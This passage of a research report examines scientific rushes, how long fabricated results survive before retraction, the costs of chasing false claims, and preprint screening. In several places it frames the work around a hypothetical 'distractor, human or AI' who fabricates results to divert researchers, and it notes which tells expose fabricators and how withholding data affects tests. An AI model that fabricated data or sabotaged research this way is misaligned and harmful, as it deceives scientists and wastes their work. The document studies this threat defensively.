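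In five of the nine episodes, the totals approached roughly the same curve. Backović suspects that the number of people in the field limits the totals, although the similarity may be a coincidence. If the size of the field does limit them, a spectacular claim would not divert many more theorists than a merely exciting one.

The model stops applying once somebody confirms or refutes the result, so it does not predict how long a false claim will last. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and the team revealed an experimental error about 190 days later. The BICEP2 telescope's 2014 report of a signal from the early universe lasted about 320 days, until a joint analysis showed how much of the signal came from dust. The 750 GeV bump lasted almost eight months, compared with 25 days for LK-99. Access to the test probably explains most of the difference.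 Hundreds of laboratories could make LK-99, but only ATLAS and CMS could collect more photon pairs, and theorists wrote papers about the bump while they waited.

### What the rushes had in common, and which claims set off none

All three claims would have mattered enormously if true. Ross Colman, who took part in a livestreamed attempt to make LK-99 at Charles University in Prague, told Harris that "we of course wanted to be part of the history". People could also respond at once with equipment and skills they already had. *Semiconducting transport in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O sintered from Pb2SO5 and Cu3P* (2023), the Beihang preprint, attributes the surge of interest to the ordinary pressure, the simple synthesis and the levitation. Griffin began calculating because standard theoretical tools could immediately test a claim in the Korean preprint. By contrast, Ranga Dias's superconductor, announced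 in March 2023, needed about 10,000 atmospheres of pressure, so few amateurs could have joined in.

The incomplete recipe probably did more to prolong the LK-99 rush than to start it. Colman complained that the instructions left out the dimensions of the equipment, how the temperature should change between stages, and the material's melting point of 925 °C. Abramian, Kuzanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Some remarks on possible superconductivity of composition Pb9CuP6O25*, warned early on that other groups would struggle to reproduce the result. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, and colleagues found at least three components in the best crystal from their batch, so laboratories following the same recipe could end up with different materials. After each failure, supporters could blame the sample, and the Indian group did try again with purer ingredients. Defenders of cold fusion similarly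 blamed failures on the palladium. However, a rush can happen without an incomplete recipe, since the 750 GeV bump came with no recipe at all.

The history of LK-99 suggests that publicity matters a great deal. The April paper had already presented the material as a room-temperature superconductor, and nobody rushed to make it. That paper was in Korean, in a small journal, while the July preprints were in English, on a server that physicists check daily, and came with a video. Richard Greene, a physicist at the University of Maryland, credits the video. "Nobody cares about a resistance versus temperature curve," he said in KUNC's *scientists are skeptical of mysterious supposedly superconductive material* (2023). Since the language, venue and video all changed at once, there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

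Researchers also benefit from publishing early. Backović thinks that ambulance chasers are driven mostly by curiosity but also strongly by ambition, because success in particle physics depends heavily on citations, which timely papers attract. Theorists responded quickly to the LK-99 claim, and the first three calculations of the material's electronic structure appeared within 24 hours of one another.

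Other claims had several of these features but drew much less effort to test them. Kumar and colleagues mention a 2018 claim that nanoparticles of silver and gold superconduct at ordinary temperature and pressure. Specialists were interested but could not reproduce it, and there was no worldwide rush to test it. After the LK-99 claim collapsed, a group of Chinese and Japanese laboratories reported a possible expulsion of magnetic fields at room temperature in a modified version of the material. That report did not start a comparable rush either. One plausible reason is that LK-99 had made people warier.

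These comparisons rest on little evidence, because claims that nobody tried to test leave little record. Nobody knows whether most striking, testable, well-publicised claims set off a rush to test them, or only a few per cent do.

### Was the LK-99 rush science working well?

Scientific American's *The Superconductor Sensation Has Fizzled, and That’s Fine* calls the episode "a classic demonstration of science in action". A columnist in Bits&Chips also saw it as an example of open science and the drive for reproducibility. There is a good case for this view, since anyone could read the preprints, dozens of studies agreed within a month, and the public got a clear answer. Fuhrer thought the Korean team were competent scientists who had been "fooled in a rather subtle and surprising way", and an open effort to reproduce their work was a good way to discover such a mistake.

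Some of the people who did the work were less happy. Andrei Bernevig, a theorist at Princeton who helped identify what LK-99 was made of, told Harris that much of the early work was rushed and that social media had been harmful: "I hope we never do science like this again." Panas (2024), in *Postmortem analysis and possible rebirth of LK-99*, argues that the affair damaged confidence in theoretical calculations, which had failed to distinguish an insulator from a potential superconductor. But Panas describes the hype as an "eye opener" about a versatile family of materials that chemists can easily make and modify.

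Testing the claim interrupted physics as a whole only slightly. Even if 200 teams took part, they were a small minority of the thousands of laboratories that Fowlie thought could make the samples, and most of the teams probably spent less than a month on the work.

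## How long do fabricated results last before they are exposed?

When journals retract fabricated results, they typically do so two to four years after publication, but the time varies widely. A study of Covid-19 patients was retracted after 13 days in 2020, while a paper on Alzheimer's disease with manipulated images was retracted after 18 years. The first public doubt often comes months before the retraction. The LK-99 claim lasted less than four weeks, much less than most fabricated results, but it was probably an honest mistake and was easy to test.

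### What the retraction records show

The most relevant sample is small. *Falsified papers in high-impact journals were slow to retract* (Trikalinos et al., 2008) examined 63 papers that 14 leading journals had retracted over alleged falsification between 1980 and early 2006. The median time to retraction was 28 months overall, 79 months when a senior researcher was implicated, and 22 months when the suspects were junior. Readers would have had little reason to single out the falsified papers, which were similar to ordinary papers from the same journals in number of authors, country, field, and first-year citations.

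Senior researchers may go undetected longer because their juniors are afraid to speak up. Part of the gap could also arise because journals go back through decades of papers once an established scientist is caught. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) reports that the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt had 69 papers retracted in 2011 alone, on average almost 80 months after publication. But Trikalinos and colleagues also measured the time from each author's first fraudulent paper to their first retraction. The median for 25 authors was 34 months, and it again took clearly longer for senior researchers.

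Larger samples mix fraud with plagiarism, honest error and other grounds for retraction. In May 2012, Steen and colleagues collected all 2,047 retracted English-language articles they could find in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, analysed 25,480 retracted research articles in all subjects from the Retraction Watch database, a public list of retractions. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) covers 15,461 retracted articles published between 2012 and 2021. Other studies cover single fields, such as *Retractions in Rheumatology*, *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* and *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*.

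| Sample | Time to retraction, all reasons | Misconduct only |
|---|---|---|
| Trikalinos and colleagues | – | Median 28 months |
| Steen and colleagues | Mean 33 months | Mean 47 months |
| Joëts and Mignon | Mean 34 months, median 21 | – |
| Articles from 2012 to 2021 | Mean 30 months | – |
| Rheumatology | Median 18 months | Median 18 months |
| Brain and spinal tumours | Median 26 months | Median 28 months |
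| Nursing | Mean 20 months | Mean 17 months |

The means are higher than the medians because a few papers take decades. The slowest in Joëts and Mignon's sample took 81 years.

In most of these samples, misconduct takes longer to correct than error. Steen and colleagues found a mean time to retraction of 26 months for error and 47 months for fraud. Joëts and Mignon estimated that papers with data problems take about 51% longer to retract than papers that were simply withdrawn, and they attributed the delay to checking raw data and repeating analyses. Nursing is the exception, with honest errors lasting 28 months on average and misconduct only 17, because of a wave of mass retractions in 2023, mostly of papers published the year before.

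Mass retractions of this kind make recent averages a poor guide to how long a carefully invented result would last. The lag before retraction also varies widely by publisher. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found a median lag of 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society whose retractions are nearly all of conference papers. The median was 4.3 years at PLoS, which publishes open-access journals.

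### Why recent frauds look short-lived

Steen and colleagues found that articles published up to 2002 took an average of 50 months to retract, while later ones took 24. Much of this difference could arise because the later papers had had less time to be caught, so science may not have become twice as fast at catching bad papers.

Suppose that ten fabricated papers appear in 2005 and another ten in 2022. In each group, two papers are exposed after one year, two after two years, two after three, two after six and two after twelve. A count of retractions at the end of 2026 will include all ten of the 2005 papers, with an average lag of 4.8 years, but only six of the 2022 papers, with an average lag of two years. The lag seems to have fallen by more than half, but only because the four slowest exposures in the 2022 group have not happened yet.

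Steen and colleagues were aware of this problem. When they grouped the same articles by year of retraction instead, the trend reversed, and the average time to retraction rose from 30 months for retractions up to 2002 to 34 months for the decade after. They also estimated how many retractions were still to come. Of the papers that journals eventually retract, they calculated that 35% are retracted within a year, 68% within three years and 83% within five. Journals had already retracted 151 articles from 2010, which implied an eventual total of about 221. This method assumes that every retraction happens within 17 years and that the past pattern of retractions continues.

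The same bias affects newer work. Joëts and Mignon estimate that the time to retraction falls by 7% with each later year of publication, but their sample contains only papers retracted by 2023, so a paper from 2020 could have a lag of at most about three years. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, left out papers published after 2021 to reduce the problem. They still found that the median lag fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about two years for those of the last decade, which they take as a sign of faster detection. Faster detection probably explains some of the fall, but a paper from 2021 had less than five years to be retracted in their data, and many retractions of 1992 papers may have come late because journals seldom retracted anything in the 1990s. In rheumatology, the median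 fell from 21 months in the 2000s to 17 months in the early 2020s, but the change was not statistically significant.

### The frauds that nobody has caught

Retraction records omit undetected frauds, of which there may be a great many. According to Steen and colleagues, journals retracted 890 of the 21.2 million articles published between 1973 and 2011 for fraud, or about one in 24,000. A review of surveys that they cite concluded that about 2% of scientists had committed fraud at least once. These figures can't be compared directly because the first counts papers and the second counts people, but that difference doesn't easily explain such a large gap. Kennedy (2024) notes that people who have investigated scientific fraud consistently believe that most of it goes undetected.

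If they are right, most fabricated papers are never exposed, and the usual figure of two to four years describes only the minority that are. The undetected papers are unlikely to be a random sample, since few people test a dull result. Retraction figures are therefore most misleading for fabricated results that attract little interest.

### From first doubt to retraction

For papers that do get caught, doubts usually surface well before the journal acts. According to PubPeer's own figures, reported in Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*, 20,784 papers had comments on the site before they were retracted, about a third of all papers retracted since the site opened in 2012. The median time from first comment to retraction was ten months. If these papers' total lag was close to the 21-month median in Joëts and Mignon's sample, the first comment came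 about a year after publication. This estimate is rough because the two samples differ and a first comment may be unrelated to the eventual reason for retraction.

Fabricated results can last more than a decade after researchers first question them publicly. In 2000, three anaesthetists published a letter calling the data of a Japanese colleague, Yoshitaka Fujii, "incredibly nice", because the side effects he reported varied too little between groups. Journals did not begin retracting his papers in bulk until 2012, after a statistical analysis of 168 of his trials. In one large study, the probability of getting the reported spread of patients' ages by chance was less than 1 in 10³³.

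Three well-known cases cover most of the range.

| Case | Published | Public doubt about the data | Retraction | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere | May 2020 | Within a week | June 2020 | Too many deaths in Australia |
| Jan Hendrik Schön | Mainly 2000 to 2002 | May 2002 | From autumn 2002 | The same graph in different papers |
| Amyloid-beta *56 | March 2006 | 2022 | June 2024 | Altered images |

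### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study that appeared to show that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug many doctors were giving to Covid-19 patients, was harming them. The data supposedly covered about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals. They came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors.

The first problem noticed was in the paper's Australian data, which included more Covid-19 deaths than the country had recorded in the period (Los Angeles Times, 2020). Surgisphere said it had mistakenly put an Asian hospital's patients in the Australian figures. James Watson, a statistician at MORU, a tropical medicine unit in Bangkok, thought many other things in the paper looked strange too. In an interview published in Menzies' *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*, he said that he and his colleagues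 wrote an open letter because *The Lancet* seemed ready to settle for a correction. According to MORU, more than 200 clinicians, statisticians and other researchers had signed it by 28 May. They asked where the data came from and called for an independent check.

Desai's three co-authors then commissioned outside reviewers to audit the database. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset or its hospital contracts, citing confidentiality, and the reviewers withdrew. On 4 June the three co-authors retracted the paper, writing that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". Their statement appears in *Thank you, James Watson. Thank you, Peter Ellis* (2020), a post on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog that also credits anonymous commenters on PubPeer. The notice does not say that anybody invented the data, although many critics think somebody did.

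The *Lancet* paper was exposed without replication. Nobody could have assembled records from hundreds of hospitals in 13 days, but one of the paper's numbers contradicted a public count. It also helped that thousands of specialists were reading every new study of the drug. A second Surgisphere study, on heart disease and Covid-19, had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 May, three weeks before the *Lancet* paper drew attention to the company. Its authors retracted it on the same day as the *Lancet* paper, The Scientist reported. A more careful fabricator would have checked the Australian total, and the *Lancet* paper might then have lasted longer, though critics also objected to its statistical analysis.

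The paper continued to receive citations after it was retracted. Joëts and Mignon counted 1,872 citations of it by February 2025, although some of those must come from articles about the scandal.

### Jan Hendrik Schön

Schön was a young physicist at Bell Labs, then one of the most admired industrial laboratories in the world. From 2000 he reported making crystals of organic molecules behave as transistors, lasers and superconductors. In October 2001 he reported a transistor whose working part was a single layer of molecules. That year his name appeared on a new paper about every eight days.

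Laboratories in several countries tried for up to two years to reproduce Schön's results and failed, but this did him surprisingly little damage. Many of his experiments depended on a very thin insulating layer of aluminium oxide that could survive a strong electric field. Nobody else could make one good enough, and he said his best layers came from an old machine at his former university in Konstanz, Germany. Groups that failed could easily believe their own layers were at fault, and few published their failures.

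Duplicated graphs exposed Schön. In the spring of 2002, scientists at Bell Labs tipped off Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that his papers about different devices seemed to contain the same data. Sohn and Paul McEuen of Cornell looked through his other papers and found more duplicates. In some, even the noise matched, although random noise should never repeat from one measurement to the next. Schön said he had sent a journal the wrong graph by mistake.

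Bell Labs appointed a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford. It examined 24 allegations and in September 2002 found misconduct in 16 of them. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his raw data, and none of his working devices survived. Bell Labs dismissed him, and over the next six months *Science* and *Nature* retracted 15 of his papers.

Schön's early papers lasted a little over two years before anybody publicly challenged the data, and the single-layer transistor result lasted about seven months. The failed replications could not prove fraud, but they probably made colleagues suspicious enough to compare the graphs. The repeated noise in those graphs was almost impossible to explain innocently. Without that evidence, Schön might have gone on for some time, although pressure to show other groups a working device was growing.

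### Amyloid-beta *56

In March 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and elsewhere published a paper in *Nature* about memory loss in mice bred to develop a form of Alzheimer's disease. They reported finding a cluster of the protein amyloid-beta in the animals' brains, which they called amyloid-beta *56 after its molecular weight. They also reported that injecting the purified cluster into healthy young rats made their memory worse. The paper was later cited about 2,500 times.

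Other groups had difficulty finding the cluster. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, a leading amyloid researcher, looked for it in human tissue and fluids and reported in 2008 that he could not find it. His report did not refute a result in mice. Such clusters are also unstable and hard to purify, so a failure to find one could always be attributed to technique, as with failures to reproduce Schön's results.

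Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, found the visible flaw about 15 years after publication. He was examining research behind an experimental Alzheimer's drug when he came across PubPeer comments about other papers by Lesné. He then looked at the 2006 paper's western blots, images in which proteins show up as dark bands. Some bands looked copied or altered. The journalist Charles Piller published the findings in *Science* in July 2022, after asking independent image analysts to review them. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024 with the agreement of every author except Lesné. Ashe accepted that the images had been manipulated but maintained that this did not change the conclusions, and her group has since published new experiments in which it again detected the cluster. The images were falsified, but whether the central finding was false is still in dispute.

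People also disagree about how far the paper misled Alzheimer's research. Those who think it did a lot of harm point out that it offered a specific culprit when failed drug trials were casting doubt on the idea that amyloid causes the disease. Piller reported that annual funding from the US National Institutes of Health for work on amyloid clusters in Alzheimer's rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021. Schrag and others worried that the paper had drawn money and young scientists towards a dead end.

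Many amyloid researchers argue that the field would have looked much the same without the *56 finding. The amyloid hypothesis dates from the early 1990s and rests heavily on genetics, because inherited mutations that increase the production of harmful amyloid cause Alzheimer's at an early age. Several groups were already studying other small amyloid clusters. The drugs that reached large trials were not designed to attack *56, and two of them, lecanemab and donanemab, have been approved in the United States after modestly slowing the disease.

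The second argument is stronger for the field as a whole. The funding figure covers every kind of amyloid cluster, so it does not measure this one paper's effect. But laboratories that looked for *56 itself probably did lose time, and nobody has counted them. Many specialists had lost interest in *56 long before 2022, so the 18-year correction lag greatly overstates how long the paper diverted them.

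### Who notices, and by what sign?

Failed replications raised doubts about Schön and amyloid-beta *56 but did not settle either case, which seems to be common. Stroebe and colleagues (2012), in *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*, reviewed a collection of known frauds and found that whistleblowers with inside information had exposed most of them. In one of these cases, the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for years until junior researchers in his own department reported him in 2011.

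Outside readers now seem to play a larger part in exposing flawed papers. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop (2026) examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations that were retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. Somebody had commented on PubPeer beforehand in 58% of cases, whereas Bishop had expected 10% to 20%. The ten most active commenters with a stable name or pseudonym were the first to comment on 27% of the papers. The comments may not always have caused the retractions, and less prominent papers probably get less attention.

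Steen and colleagues found that fraudulent papers were retracted slightly sooner in more highly cited journals, but the journal's standing explained only about 1% of the variation in time to retraction. It seems to matter more whether a paper contains something that a reader can check from a desk, such as a public death count, a repeated graph or a copied band.

These signs mostly result from carelessness, and a capable fabricator could avoid many of them. An anonymous distractor, human or AI, would also have no nearby colleagues to become suspicious and no employer to investigate. But Schön had the reputation of Bell Labs behind him, and the Surgisphere papers had a well-known Harvard cardiologist as lead author. Readers trusted them more than they would trust an unknown author, whom they would probably ask for samples or raw data much sooner.

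## What does it cost to chase a false result?

A false result can cost other people time and money in four ways. Researchers test it, they build new projects on it, someone investigates how it came about, and afterwards scientists may avoid honest work on the same subject. The costs of some tests and investigations are known, and economists have measured the avoidance in citations, papers and grants. Nobody has measured how much work builds on false results, so any figure is a guess. Most of the evidence comes from biomedicine. In the best-documented project in that field, a careful test of one paper cost about $50,000 and took nearly four years.

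### The hunt for STAP cells

In January 2014, *Nature* published two papers by Haruko Obokata, a little-known biologist at the Japanese state-backed institute RIKEN, and colleagues in Japan and the United States. The papers described a surprisingly easy way to make stem cells. According to *After Riken Confirms Misconduct in STAP Cell Papers, Obokata Haruko Fights Back*, the team stressed cells from infant mice, for instance by soaking them in weak acid. The cells supposedly became pluripotent, meaning they could grow into any tissue in the body. The team called this stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency, or STAP.

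As with LK-99, the claim would have mattered a great deal if true, and many laboratories already had what they needed to test it. Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell biologist at the University of California, Davis, invited them to report their attempts on his blog. About ten did so within three weeks, and none reported a clear success, although most had not used the same type of cell as Obokata. Readers also found altered and reused images in the papers, and by the start of April a RIKEN committee had confirmed two instances of misconduct. The authors retracted both papers in July, five months after publication.

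Testing continued well after that. RIKEN had begun its own attempt to reproduce STAP, and in *Update regarding the STAP cell issue* (2014) it announced that Obokata would take part under supervision from July to November, a decision it admitted was controversial. *Results of an attempt to reproduce the STAP phenomenon* (2016) reports that the treated cells failed the decisive test because they could not help to form a chimera, an animal that grows from a mixture of two sets of cells. In September 2015, *Nature* published results from seven laboratories in the United States, China, the Netherlands and Israel, whose 133 attempts had all failed, as The Japan Times reported in *Seven labs worldwide confirm STAP cells cannot be reproduced* (2015). One of the laboratories was at Harvard Medical School, where a co-author of the original papers worked. An analysis of RIKEN's stored samples, published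 at the same time, showed that the supposed STAP stem cells had come from ordinary embryonic stem cells.

These later results probably changed few specialists' minds, but RIKEN had a public scandal to settle, and it paid for much more than experiments. The Japan Times (2015) reported that Japan's Board of Audit put RIKEN's total spending on STAP, including the original research, at about ¥145 million. The breakdown below comes from Christian Today's *STAP細胞の不正調査に9千万円超=会計検査院調べ* (2015).

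| What RIKEN paid for | Millions of yen |
|---|---|
| The original STAP research | 53.2 |
| Legal advice, mental health care for staff and similar | 38.2 |
| The investigating committee and analysis of stored samples | 23.5 |
| Verification experiments and travel for observers | 17.3 |
| A reform committee, publicity and similar | 12.5 |

The aftermath cost RIKEN about ¥91.7 million (roughly $870,000 at the time), 1.7 times what it had spent on the research. Less than a fifth of the total went on the verification experiments. The Japan Times (2015) had earlier reported nearly ¥40 million for checking the experiments and investigating the allegations, a sum that probably excludes legal fees, counselling and publicity.

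The audit covers only RIKEN, and nobody seems to have added up what other laboratories spent. If 50 to 200 of them each had one person work on the claim for a month, they spent 4 to 17 person-years in total. This estimate is a guess based on how simple the method looked, but it is close to the range for LK-99.

### The price of a careful test

The attempts on Knoepfler's blog were quick and informal. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was at the other extreme. It ran from 2013 to 2020 and set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, but completed 50 experiments from 23 papers (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

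| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Chosen for replication | 193 |
| After discussion with the original authors | 110 |
| In protocols sent for peer review | 97 |
| In accepted protocols | 87 |
| Started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

The largest loss came before any laboratory work. The team could not repeat any of the 193 experiments from the published description alone, so it had to ask the original authors about every one. The raw data were public for only four experiments, and for 68% the authors shared no data, not even summary figures. Authors were extremely helpful for about a quarter of the experiments, but for about a third they gave no help or never replied.

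Materials could be hard to get even when authors were willing to share them. In one case, the authors agreed to send a plasmid, a ring of DNA that the experiment needed, but the two institutions had not finished the paperwork after more than a year. The team eventually remade the plasmid from scratch.

Other experiments failed in the laboratory before they could test the claim. One paper reported that brain tumours grow some of their own blood vessels and that killing those cells shrinks the tumour. To check this, the replication team needed at least 80% of its cancer cells to carry a particular gene. It tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and stopped because the costs kept rising. The team spent the money without learning whether the original finding was true.

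The average replication took 197 weeks from choosing the paper to having the result accepted for publication, and less than half of that time was laboratory work. Errington and colleagues had budgeted $25,000 per paper but spent $52,574, or $1.52 million over 29 papers. At one point they call the $52,574 the cost per experiment, but the total is correct only if it is the cost per paper. The spending figures leave out administration, donated chemicals and discounts from the laboratories.

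If a researcher costs $125,000 a year with overheads, $52,574 would pay for about five months of one person's time, or less after buying mice and chemicals. The estimate for LK-99 was under two months per team. A careful test in cancer biology therefore takes perhaps two or three times as much work as a hasty one in materials science, but the work is spread over years.

Cooperating poorly with replicators can both help and hurt a distractor. Withholding data makes each test slower and more expensive, and it would not look suspicious because so many honest authors do the same. But researchers who can't get the data or the materials often give up before starting a test, and then it diverts none of their effort.

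A completed replication does not always end the argument either. Before one team tested a drug on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, reviewers accepted that the team could not get all the original cell lines. When the result was negative, they suggested that the different cells might explain it and wanted the replication labelled inconclusive, but the team refused. Another laboratory would need to run further experiments to find out whether the reviewers were right.

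### Replicating on a small budget

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which reported in 2025, did its replications far more cheaply. It repeated published Brazilian experiments that used one of three common methods: a test of whether cells are alive, a way of measuring gene activity, and a maze for measuring anxiety in rodents. The organisers planned 180 replications, three for each of 60 experiments (*How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*, eLife). 56 laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments, and the organisers judged 90 of the replications valid (*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*). Depending on the criterion, between 15% and 45% of the findings replicated.

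The project took seven years and cost about $240,000, as Ovenden (2026) reports in *What a 7-Year Replication Project Says About Your Lab*. That is about $1,700 per replication, or $2,700 per valid one. Simple methods partly explain why this is less than in the cancer project. The total also can't include much of the researchers' pay, because it comes to only about $1,100 over seven years for each of the 213 participants counted by the University of São Paulo. It is close to the grant of about $275,000 reported in eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research*. Most of the true cost was probably time that the participants' employers paid for, and most laboratories would pay for chasing a false claim in the same way.

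The SCORE programme in the social sciences gives another idea of the labour involved. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, has 292 authors, or nearly two for each of the 164 papers tested, though nobody has published how many hours they worked. A reanalysis needs no new experiment and should take much less work, but the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers assessed. Analysts got at least approximately the same result 91% of the time when the original data and code were both available, but only 38% of the time when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

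### Building on a result that is false

The most often quoted figure for the cost of fraud measures the grant money spent producing fraudulent papers, not the money spent chasing their results. Stern, Casadevall and colleagues (2014), in *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications*, looked at 291 American papers retracted for misconduct, nearly all for fabricated or falsified data. They could trace US National Institutes of Health (NIH) money to 149 of these. They divided each grant by the number of papers it had supported and added up the shares for each retracted paper. The median was $239,381 per paper and the mean $392,582.

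This counts only what the NIH paid for the false papers themselves, not what other scientists spent because they believed them. Stern and colleagues say that they did not measure that second cost and that it might be larger. Their method would assign no NIH cost to a paper that an outsider fabricated without a grant, however many laboratories it misled.

*Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014), a study of 1,104 retracted biomedical papers, allows a rough guess at the cost. In 589 of the papers, fraud or error had left nothing that later researchers could rely on. Between the publication of each of these and the year of its retraction, other authors published an average of about 16 or 17 papers on the same narrow subject. Only 7.9% of those cited it, or about 1.3 per retracted paper. If each citing paper cost as much as Stern and colleagues' median paper, and if all of that work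 depended on the false result, the loss would be about $310,000 per retraction.

The true figure could be much higher or lower. Scientists cite many papers in passing, so the false result probably did little or no harm to most of the citing papers. But the count leaves out citing papers on more distant subjects, and projects that failed because they relied on a false result and never produced a paper. Those failed projects may well be the largest part of the loss, and they leave hardly any public record.

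A few cases also mattered much more than the average one. In 2005, the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and colleagues reported making stem cells from cloned human embryos. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat or extend the work before the journal retracted the paper less than a year later. The stem-cell researcher Robert Lanza said it had "sent a lot of scientists on a wild goose chase".

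### Investigating what happened

Formal investigations are expensive because they need lawyers, senior scientists and extensive record-keeping. Michalek, Hutson and colleagues (2010), in *The costs and underappreciated consequences of research misconduct*, put the direct cost of one American case at nearly $525,000. Stern and colleagues cite a later analysis of 17 cases with totals from about $100,000 to $2 million, though those totals include the original research grants. RIKEN's $870,000 is within that range.

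Accounts like these leave out the worst consequences. Yoshiki Sasai, a senior co-author of the STAP papers, died by suicide in August 2014. RIKEN's investigators had cleared him of misconduct but criticised his supervision.

An anonymous distractor would cause much less of this expense because there would be no employer to hold an inquiry, though the journal or preprint server would still have to deal with complaints. But if an AI system put false data into an honest laboratory's work, the laboratory's institution might have to run a full investigation of people who had done nothing wrong, and might find it hard to clear them.

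### Distrust of honest neighbours

Azoulay and colleagues mainly studied how a retraction affects other people's work on the same subject. They used PubMed's keywords to find papers related to each retracted one, excluding any that shared an author with it. They then compared citations to these related papers, before and after the retraction, with citations to the papers printed next to them in the same journal issues.

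The retracted papers lost about 69% of their citations. Their neighbours, though not accused of any wrongdoing or error, lost about 6%. The loss grew over the following years and showed no sign of recovery. Neighbours lost nothing when the cause of the retraction was plagiarism or a publisher's mistake. Among retractions that invalidated the findings, neighbours of deliberate frauds lost nearly 8%, while neighbours of honest mistakes had no detectable loss. Neighbours in fast-growing subjects lost the most, about 14%, compared with 3% elsewhere.

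Scientists also published less on the affected subjects. Azoulay and colleagues' estimates imply about 27% fewer new papers than in comparison fields, and 74% less NIH money. The funding figure exaggerates the change because it counts only grants that led to papers on the subject, so it falls automatically when scientists write fewer papers. The subjects are very narrow, averaging about four papers a year, so a 27% drop is roughly one paper a year.

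It isn't clear how much of this is waste. Scientists may have learned that the subject was less promising than it had seemed, in which case they were right to leave. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that many were also protecting their reputations, because academics cited the neighbouring papers about 5% less after a retraction, while company scientists, who have less reason to worry about academic standing, cited them almost as often as before. The difference appeared mainly in basic research, and Azoulay and colleagues accept that they can't completely separate the two explanations. They also can't tell where the researchers who left went. Most presumably did something useful elsewhere, so the missing papers shouldn't all be counted as lost effort.

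Someone who wanted to steer a field could gain more from this avoidance than from the time researchers spend on testing. Exposing a fraud ends most of the testing, but it may also drive people away from a subject worth studying. It is uncertain whether an anonymous fabrication would have the same effect. The frauds in this sample came from identifiable scientists, often with several retracted papers, and researchers may dismiss a false claim more easily when it comes from an unknown author.

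### What researchers gain from a failed test

Some of the effort is not wasted. Stern and colleagues note that research behind a retracted paper can still provide useful information for other studies, as it did in the Hwang case. In 2007, Harvard researchers showed that some of his team's lesser claims pointed to other ways of making stem cells, including parthenogenesis, in which an egg develops without being fertilised. But this took two years to establish, and Azoulay and colleagues blame the delay partly on scientists avoiding everything connected with Hwang.

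Organised replications produce useful materials and lessons even when the result is negative. The cancer project put its remade plasmid in a public repository, where any laboratory can order it, and published its protocols and data. In Brazil, 53 of the 143 replications were invalid, and Ovenden thinks the most revealing finding was how often the work failed because of unclear protocols and poor record-keeping. Laboratories can fix those problems, which should also improve their other research.

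Training is a weaker reason to discount the loss from chasing a false result. A student who spends two months trying to make STAP cells will learn to culture cells, but would have learned the same on a sound project and might have had a result to publish. Only the benefit beyond what a sound project would have provided should offset the loss, and nobody has measured it. It is probably smallest when teams hurry to replicate a result.

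## What do preprint servers catch?

A preprint server is the quickest way to put a false result in front of people who might test it. arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv refuse papers that are off-topic, incomplete or visibly careless, but they do not test whether the data are real. Between October 2025 and May 2026, arXiv tightened its rules three times because of AI-written submissions. The changes make it harder for strangers and careless authors to post, but a careful fabrication from someone with ordinary credentials would probably still get through.

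### What the screeners look for

arXiv relies on hundreds of volunteer specialists, who check that each submission is in a suitable category and would interest professional researchers. *Volunteer Moderators*, a page on arXiv's site, describes these as "quick checks" and explains that a paper goes online unless a moderator objects. arXiv can decline a paper that contains falsified data, but a moderator will notice only if the falsification shows in the text. New authors also need an endorsement, which *Math Endorsement* describes as a way to verify that they belong to the scientific community.

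The physicist Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, calls this screening "career review" rather than peer review. He told Singh (2025) that an experienced moderator could often see at a glance whether an author knew the field's literature and methods. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, and clumsy writing helped them spot bad work. Language models now write fluent abstracts for papers whose arguments skip large steps, and moderators have to follow the logic to notice the gaps.

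bioRxiv, for biology, and medRxiv, for medicine, check submissions for plagiarism and ask scientists to confirm that each paper is genuine research in form. medRxiv also requires a statement of ethical approval and, for clinical trials, a registration number. Its screeners consider whether a paper could endanger the public if it were wrong, and can tell the authors to go through peer review first. A screener can look up a registration number, but it shows only that somebody registered a trial, not that any patients took part.

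### The new rules at arXiv

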